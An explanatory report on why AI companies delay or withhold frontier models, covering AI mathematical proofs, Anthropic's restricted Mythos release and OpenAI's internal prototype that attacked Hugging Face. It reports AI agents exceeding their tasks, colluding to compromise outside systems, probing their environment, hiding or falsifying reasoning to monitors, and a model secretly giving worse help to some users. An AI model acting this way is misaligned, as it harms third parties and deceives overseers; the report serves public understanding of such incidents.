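The zeros of the zeta function carry information about how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reports that an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "Take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had previously proved. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

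On 20 November Alpöge published a full proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

This proof involved far more human guidance than most of OpenAI's October results. Mathematicians proved a simpler version of the hypothesis long ago. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that vanishes to a high order at many points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge found a simple setting in which two ideas could be combined to imitate it, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed chaining theta lifts, which are operations that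 turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, with each link imitating one more order of vanishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

It is much less clear than in OpenAI's case how the research version of Claude that Alpöge used differed from the models on sale. The failed attempt earlier in the year does not settle this, because Claude may have improved since then, or it may have needed a number theorist who had been preparing for this problem since his student days. Alpöge also had a new idea to start from. His timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, begins with one of the results OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement.

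Almost nobody expected this. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. Secrecy kept forecasters from using the best models, but people inside the companies were surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the six problems that the company gave its model in September, "We didn't expect it to solve any". Knowing what insiders knew in August would therefore have improved the forecasts only somewhat.

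### How long the public waited

By December 2026 it was still uncertain whether customers could use the model behind OpenAI's autumn results. In October OpenAI wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly. On 17 November it began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls its "new frontier model for your hardest projects". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The timing suggests that Astra might be the same model or a descendant of it, but a week later Mills still described the model behind the hundreds of proofs as unreleased.

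GPT-6.2 Astra may have reached some customers early. *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that from 31 October some Codex users found the model's name in their usage records, although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. In one account it had handled about a fifth of the requests. On 3 November OpenAI published a score of 0.875 for a "newer internal model" on an engineering design test, compared with 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. Developers guessed that the internal model was GPT-6.2, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

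Each delay in the table runs from the first public sign of the model or result, except GPT-4's, which runs from the month OpenAI gave for the end of training.

| System | Starting date | When the public could use it | Delay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months | The day in August; an early version was in Bing from 7 February |
| Q*, then o1-preview | 22 November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 9.7 months | Only anonymous sources link the two |
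| Full o1 | 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 2.8 months | OpenAI may have changed the model in between |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 3.8 months | OpenAI sold a different model under the same name |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | 27 November 2025 | 4.3 months | The end date is for DeepSeek's specialised model |
| Google's Olympiad model | 21 July 2025 | 12 February 2026 at the latest | Up to 6.8 months | An earlier Deep Think may have been as good |
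| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | 8 September 2026 | 17 November 2026, if it became GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.3 months, or not yet over | Whether the two are related |
| OpenAI's engineering model | 3 November 2026 | 17 November 2026, if it was GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 weeks | Whether the two are the same |
| Anthropic's research Claude | 20 November 2026, or 10 August if the version was the same | Not by 24 November 2026 | At least 4 days, or at least 3.5 months | Whether Anthropic used one version or two |

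Most of these delays last two to seven months, and they don't get steadily longer. A company needs about a few months to finish and test a model, so the delays alone are weak evidence that companies withhold finished systems for years. The longest delay, for Q*, probably started with an early experiment rather than something OpenAI could have sold.

But a delay of a few months can hide more than it used to. In late 2023 the leaked ability was grade-school mathematics. In September 2026 a model a few weeks newer than the public one could solve three times as many of the open problems OpenAI had selected. If AI speeds up AI research, the gap in ability could widen even with the same delay.

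### The results that outsiders never see

The table can include only models that companies chose to show or that somebody leaked. Suppose a company builds ten strong internal models, sells six of them after three months and never sells the other four. It publicises results from five of the six, because it wants customers to look forward to them, and from one of the four. An outsider would count six models and find that the company had kept back one of them, or 17%, when it had actually kept back four of ten, or 40%.

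Starting dates have a similar problem, because a company may have had an ability for months before showing it. The true delay would then be longer than the one in the table. We know this wasn't the case for the two largest results of 2026, because OpenAI's model had only just begun training and Alpöge finished his proof four days before he released it. We have no such information for the Olympiad models.

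Selective disclosure can also make internal models look better than they are. Companies show successes, preferably ones that outsiders can verify, so mathematics is heavily over-represented, although ability there may not carry over to other work. OpenAI reduced this bias in October by publishing how many problems it had attempted, along with estimates of the computation used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Readers can now compare the model's successes with its failures, but only in mathematics and only for the model OpenAI chose to discuss.

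### Results as advertising

The Navier–Stokes effort cost several times the $1 million prize. OpenAI said it would not claim the money and that its goal was to "report on the substantial progress of our AI models." Willison thought OpenAI had heard that AI was solving Millennium problems and saw a chance to demonstrate its latest model. Competition also affected who got credit. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI was willing to have him write a paper about its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because Alpöge worked for a rival.

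Companies also have a scientific reason to attempt such problems, since one whose model scores 98% on the hardest benchmark needs a harder test. OpenAI could have done this privately, but publishing the results signals to customers and investors that better products are coming, and it may help with hiring. Both companies employ mathematicians, and in October OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

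The timing of the Riemann proof raised the same suspicion. A photograph with Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) shows Anthropic's executives at the Nasdaq ceremony for the company's first sale of shares on 19 November, one day before Alpöge announced the proof. Alpöge called the cynical view of the timing false and wrote that there had been a constraint to respect. The order of events partly supports him, because he had the proof by 16 November, and a company that wanted to use it to raise its share price would have announced it before selling the shares.

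A commercial motive doesn't make a verified proof less reliable, but it suggests that companies are keener to reveal what their unreleased models can do than we would expect from a commercial explanation that emphasizes secrecy. OpenAI told its rivals in September that it had a much stronger model, and a mathematician at Anthropic used what it published in October as a starting point for a more famous result six weeks later.

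## Withheld models and the reasons given: Claude Mythos Preview and after

A company can advertise a model's results, such as a mathematical proof, without letting anyone use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's abilities at length and set a price for it, but refused to sell it to the general public. Anthropic said the model was too good at breaking into computers. Critics suspected that the company lacked the chips to run it for everyone, or wanted the attention.

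### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Outsiders learned of the model in March through a data leak that Fortune (2026) first reported. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company's safety policy required it to publish an analysis within 30 days of some internal deployments. If that requirement applied here, the system card was 12 days late.

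Anthropic offered the model to partners through Project Glasswing, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model's price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times that of Claude Opus, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page about one of the model's successors.

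According to the system card, Mythos Preview could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't yet know about (zero-day vulnerabilities). It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should not allow. In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of Firefox, removed some of the browser's defences and asked for working exploits. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two flaws.

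The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a large improvement. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

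Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which at the partners' prices would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. A criminal group could afford that. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, modelled on industrial equipment, that no earlier model had finished.

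### Danger of misuse

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, mainly in writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

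Anthropic had worrying test results, but no rule required it to act on them. A footnote in the system card states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the company's safety policy, and the card concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic may have met a danger that its policy did not cover well, but outsiders still can't check the decision against a threshold that the company had set beforehand.

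Competitors' releases also made the restriction look less necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general sale within weeks, and sceptics noted that it scored about as well on several hacking tests without causing a disaster. Epoch AI replied that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests that were too easy to show a difference between the models. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend and that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave its partners was seven months ahead. If OpenAI improved at the pace of the trend, it would have needed about four months to catch up, though the uncertainty on both figures is large. Holding the model back could therefore give defenders a short but useful head start.

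*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, recounts that an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The breach makes the restriction less effective as a precaution, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had another motive.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public at twice the price of Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the release with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 has filters that block hacking and sensitive biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant filters lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners.

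Anthropic had described roughly this plan in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The card said that general-release models with strong hacking skills would block prohibited uses and most of the riskier legitimate ones, and that the company was still developing the safeguards. A company that had invented the danger for effect would not have needed to build filters that annoyed its customers, though it could have written the same plan. Anthropic later acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's filters too broad.

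### Shortage of computing power

According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI instead told its investors that Anthropic delayed the model because it lacked computing power. The Executive Brief, summarizing the competing theories in *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, says that large new computing deals could have made the June release possible.

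The prices fit this account. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus, while Fable 5 cost only twice as much. By November Anthropic was charging $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the April price. Serving only partners also saved a lot of computing. The $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens, or about 8,000 each if shared among 100 million users.

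A company that is short of chips can raise its price further, limit how much each customer uses or keep the model for its most expensive plan, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4.5. It has no obvious reason to restrict paying customers to cybersecurity work. A shortage also can't explain why only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, since Fable and Mythos are the same model and an answer from either takes about as much computing power. A shortage may well have delayed the general release until June. But the claim that Anthropic was short of chips came from a competitor that wanted its own investors to believe it, and Anthropic has not published figures that would settle the question.

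### Publicity

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described Anthropic's approach as "Scare, hype, release." In 2019 OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, then released it. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Altman made a similar complaint about Mythos Preview in April, comparing Anthropic to somebody who has built a bomb and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026).

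Anthropic gained from the attention. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, and by the time *Closing the AI Security Gap* appeared, a new round was expected to value it at around $900 billion, according to news reports. Fortune noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its sale of shares. However, Anthropic's value could have risen because of its sales or the quality of the model, and nobody has separated these from the effect of the warning.

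Publicity explains the announcement better than the restriction. A company can get headlines from a dramatic warning and start selling a week later, but Anthropic turned customers away for two months. Marcus also argued that the world had not ended, but he wrote this when the public had only just received the model, and only with filters. Altman's own company did much the same as Anthropic. In April it announced GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version with stronger hacking skills and fewer restrictions, and offered it only to vetted defenders. GPT-5.5 Cyber followed three weeks later on similar terms.

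Of the three reasons, only the danger of misuse explains who got access and what they could do with it. Computing power could have affected the timing, and publicity could have affected the tone.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues for a subtler version of the commercial explanation, in which Anthropic believes its warnings and the measures it takes because of them also happen to be good for business. With Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from firms it had promised to keep nothing from. It said it needed the data to detect misuse and would not train on them. Stratechery expects Anthropic to train on them eventually, because records of real work are so valuable for improving models.

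Anthropic also made Fable 5 give worse help to people building advanced language models, without telling them when it was doing so. The company wrote that it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards, and estimated that the measure affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made Fable openly pass such requests to an older model. The measure protects Anthropic's lead and, if the company is right about the danger, the public too, so we can't tell from it alone which purpose mattered more. The restriction on hacking is easier to interpret because Anthropic gave up paying customers, most of whom were not its competitors.

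### The June order

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Its legal basis was export controls, rules that normally limit what companies can sell abroad.

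The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this method had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outside testers had found no method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking skills. According to Stratechery, the report to the government seems to have come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for customers.

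The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers had been without it for 19 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the change to additional safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

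Precaution explains these 19 days, but it was the government's precaution rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard would halt almost all new releases in the industry. It would also have accepted a law that let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had a finished product, had customers for it and intended to sell it, but an outsider who saw only that the most capable model had disappeared might have suspected a commercial decision or a technical failure.

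### Later delays and what they cost

In September OpenAI decided not to release a model, though no government had ordered it to withhold the model. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

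OpenAI lost some weeks of sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to offer and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The shelved model's faults would also have made it a worse product. A bank doesn't want an agent that deceives its staff or exceeds its authority, so OpenAI might have shelved the model out of ordinary concern for quality. By contrast, security firms would have paid for Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore evidence for the capability-limit explanation as well as for precaution, since OpenAI evidently could not fix the model in time.

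On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

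In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay in December postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The figure is probably so low partly because smaller experiments continue during the delay.

If the estimate is right, the training delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would make a large sacrifice for safety, because the company loses little progress by it, though it could still lose customers if a product arrives six weeks late. The pause on releases could cost it more revenue, since the pause has no fixed end and competitors can keep selling better models. But Anthropic began the pause from a comfortable position. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and in the company's own comparison the model beat GPT-6 Astra on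 every general test for which both had a score. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, so the advantage may not last. The cost of the pause will become clear only if Anthropic has a finished model, loses sales to a better one and still delays the release.

### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills had reported that employees at both companies doubted whether their strongest models could ever be released safely. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning had made the problem worse, because training a model to earn more rewards also makes it better at earning them by cheating. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems,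 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility began in training. Neither spokesperson disputed that the companies had much stronger models.

Mills has a large number of sources, more than two dozen people, but doesn't name them. The article also gives no test scores, so a reader cannot tell how far ahead the models are, how often they misbehaved or whether the two companies have the same problem. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. The solutions to open mathematical problems support the claim that the models are unusually capable, but are not evidence about how dangerous the models are.

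Even if the sources are right, the report doesn't clearly separate precaution from a limit on what the companies can do. The companies may have models they consider too dangerous to release because nobody yet knows how to make such models obey. Solving that problem would remove both obstacles.

### Keeping a model inside

Some of Mills's sources would let companies keep their most capable models internal and offer the public narrower products for business, science or mathematics. This is close to the strategy that Big Technology thought might be profitable. Anthropic already uses Mythos 5.2 to run its security product, Claude Security, although most customers can't use the model directly. Stratechery expects Anthropic to sell more finished tools for particular kinds of work while restricting direct access to its models and citing safety as the reason.

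A company can also gain by using the model for its own research. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI help. The company cautioned that research also depends on computing power, so progress speeds up much less than individual work does. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

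These figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress Anthropic gained from using the model internally. Suppose the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the rate of progress, the power is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the rate by 4^0.19, or 1.3. Anthropic's staff used the model for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, so at 1.3 times the normal rate they would have gained about four and a half extra weeks of progress. The true advantage over competitors was probably smaller, because competitors also had AI help and the survey answers were only impressions. Anthropic also found that several of the major research contributions first credited to the model were smaller than claimed.

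A head start of a few weeks matters more if it compounds, with each internal model helping to build the next. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post by a forecaster who thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, focuses on this concern. The post argues that a model used to automate AI research shapes the goals of its successors, so a dangerous system may already be beyond correction by the time a company tests it for release. If a company delays only the release, development continues at full speed while the public and the government see less of what AI can do, and power becomes more concentrated in the company. The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

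The same post acknowledges that public release has drawbacks. Criminals get the model too, and competitors can use it to speed up their own research or train on its answers. The author thinks that permanently keeping the public a step behind might even be the best protection against misuse in the near future, but that companies would find this very expensive and hard to sustain. Society could also be less prepared for a sudden release after a long delay than for a series of smaller releases.

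Internal-only use also carries a security risk. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading companies can probably keep out criminal gangs but not the most capable states. A model too dangerous to sell is an attractive target for theft, especially in a helpful-only version.

Anthropic's measures in November partly matched the post's recommendation, since they slowed training and restricted internal use as well as release. The restriction on internal use is small. With the factor of 1.3 from the calculation above, Anthropic would lose about four days of extra progress by waiting 14 days, although newer models probably help researchers more than Mythos Preview did.

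## An undisclosed research model revealed by accident: OpenAI, July 2026

An AI model can affect people outside the company that developed it even if it is never released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not announced and did not plan to sell. OpenAI had to explain what had happened, so outsiders learned a good deal about an experiment they would probably never have heard of otherwise.

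### The order of disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system was responsible, but the company did not know which model the system ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted model with openly available weights. It did not mention the possibility of an AI company's unreleased model.

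OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to examine its tests, and a day later it connected them to the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model", and wrote that for the test it had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

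This told outsiders little about the second model. AI executives called for more details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 28 July OpenAI added a correction to its statement, saying that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype "never intended for public release", and that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access.

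OpenAI followed with a full account on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May and June the company began reinforcement-learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. One of these models, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove the incident. In a longer technical report, OpenAI added that only a small number of its staff had used the model, and that the company had trained it for abilities including persistence and collaboration between agents.

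According to the technical report, OpenAI had stopped all work with the model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that few people had been using. If OpenAI needed several days to find every version of one family, an outsider has little hope of counting a company's experimental models.

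### From "pre-release model" to prototype

The change of wording matters because it implies something different about what customers are missing. A pre-release model is an unfinished product, which customers would expect to get within a few months, as they did with most of the systems that OpenAI had demonstrated early. They would have no release date to expect for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Outsiders can't estimate how many such prototypes exist from the delay between demonstration and launch, because OpenAI neither demonstrates nor launches them.

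The correction also suited OpenAI, which was about to launch GPT-6 Astra. It stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, which, as Fortune (2026) noted, answered concerns that a model involved in the attack would soon be on sale. However, according to the August technical report, another internal model from the same family as Astra had gained unauthorised access within OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI did not intend to release this model either, and had given it different post-training from Astra's. The correction was accurate, since that model had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's research models and products were less separate than it suggested.

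"Never intended for public release" also applies only to a particular set of weights. A company can train a prototype to try out a method, discard it and use the method in its next product. It can also use the prototype to generate training data for other models. METR, which also assesses models inside AI companies, did not examine in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) whether this prototype would have contributed to products. OpenAI had already derived other models from it, so it was probably useful for further development.

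In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." OpenAI did describe the hacking abilities involved as state of the art, and a company can benefit from a reputation for having powerful models. But OpenAI made the statement only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, and the aftermath set OpenAI back. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Publicity may have influenced the wording, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI disclosed the incident.

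### Ability, training or restrictions

The prototype could have behaved differently from OpenAI's products because it was more capable, had different training or was under fewer restrictions. The reports support some of these explanations better than others.

OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, and without the usual instructions and automatic checks. It later found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Some agents also had far more computation for reasoning than any customer could buy, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to go beyond their task. An outsider who compared the incident with ChatGPT's behaviour could therefore easily mistake a difference in settings for a difference in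 ability.

But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with reduced safeguards in the same tests, so reduced safeguards can't explain why the prototype did most of the damage. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't by itself show that the prototype was more likely to attack, because OpenAI might have started many more copies of it.

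A fairer comparison includes only agents that were in contact with one another. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's main set of records from these agents contains 1,074 from the prototype and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its 122 agents took part (29%), compared with about 665 of the prototype's 1,074 (62%). Agents running on the prototype were therefore about twice as likely to join in. This estimate is rough because METR's percentages are approximate and the agents started at different times with different amounts of computation.

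Different training is the best-supported reason for this gap. OpenAI had deliberately trained the prototype to keep going and to work with other agents. In a training run that contributed to the prototype, OpenAI found that it had also accidentally rewarded some attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding computer systems, and that such attempts had become more common as training went on. Part of what set the prototype apart was therefore a defect that no customer would have wanted.

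The evidence for greater general ability is weaker. OpenAI called the prototype "even more capable" than its product, but its description of the two models gives no test scores comparing them. METR could not run the prototype because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI also removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used the model, to protect its intellectual property. It is hard to judge the prototype's ability from the attack because hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. METR believed the agents had together reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

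GPT-4.5 was too large to serve cheaply, but the prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and should have cost roughly as much per token, so its size alone would not have kept it off the market. The reports also don't describe a finished alternative that managers rejected because customers would not pay for it. OpenAI wanted persistence and teamwork in its models, and it relied on both for its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The prototype looks more like an early attempt at abilities the company hoped to use than a design it had passed over.

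Precaution explains why OpenAI deactivated the model in July, but OpenAI had already decided not to release it and has given no detailed reason for that decision. Research companies often build things only to learn from them. This practice is compatible with any of the three explanations, but it rules out the simplest version of the commercial one, that companies train only the models they expect to sell.

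If the prototype was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, customers may not have had to wait long for a model as good as the prototype. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra eight days after the August report. We can't tell whether Astra matched the prototype without a direct comparison, but nothing in the reports suggests that the prototype was years ahead.

### What outsiders could have discovered

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), the security researcher Thorsten Holz uses these events to argue that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. He credits companies for reporting that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, but argues that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

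This is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and when the two companies compared notes on 20 July, the name of one of OpenAI's servers had already turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, but it would have had no obvious way to find out that the model was an unreleased prototype or what OpenAI had trained it to do. Even METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, depended on the company for records.

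Holz's argument fits Anthropic's case better. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

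One of the three Claude models involved was an "internal research test model", which Anthropic also described as its latest. It was the only one that stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. Still, the contrast with OpenAI's prototype shows that a newer, less public model doesn't necessarily behave worse.

Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August, after a leak. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta confirmed the incident later that day without naming the model. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), so it was not a secret experiment.

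Holz calls all of these research models, but most were products. The three companies' disclosures of attacks on outside organisations involved six models, and only OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's test model were internal-only. Anthropic offered one of the four products, Mythos 5, only to trusted partners. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders see of companies' tests than of how many unreleased models the companies have.

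### Why accidents give a biased sample

Accidents have one advantage over announcements as evidence, because a company doesn't choose which experiments go wrong. In May, OpenAI publicised an internal model that had resolved the unit distance conjecture. Two months later, in a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by the model during limited use by staff. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* adds that OpenAI had paused the model after it left its test environment and posted on GitHub.

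But accidents reveal some kinds of experiment more often than others. A model is much more likely to affect outsiders if it can use computers, works for days and is being tested on hacking. If a company trained a model that learns from its users, or one that disagrees with them more often, no other company's security staff would notice.

Suppose a company has ten experimental models, two built for persistent computer work and eight for other purposes. Each of the two has a 30% chance of causing an incident that becomes public, and each of the eight has a 1% chance. The expected number of public incidents is 0.6 from the first group and 0.08 from the second. Models built for persistent computer work would then make up about 88% of the experiments revealed by accident, but only 20% of all the company's experiments.

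Whether a company has an incident to report also depends on how it sets up its tests. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's and Anthropic's incidents to configuration errors that left their models connected to the internet. Both companies had worked with the same testing firm, Irregular, which told Reuters that the problem was identical in the two cases, as The News reported. A company with equally capable or even stronger models might have had no incident if it had used another contractor or isolated its tests better.

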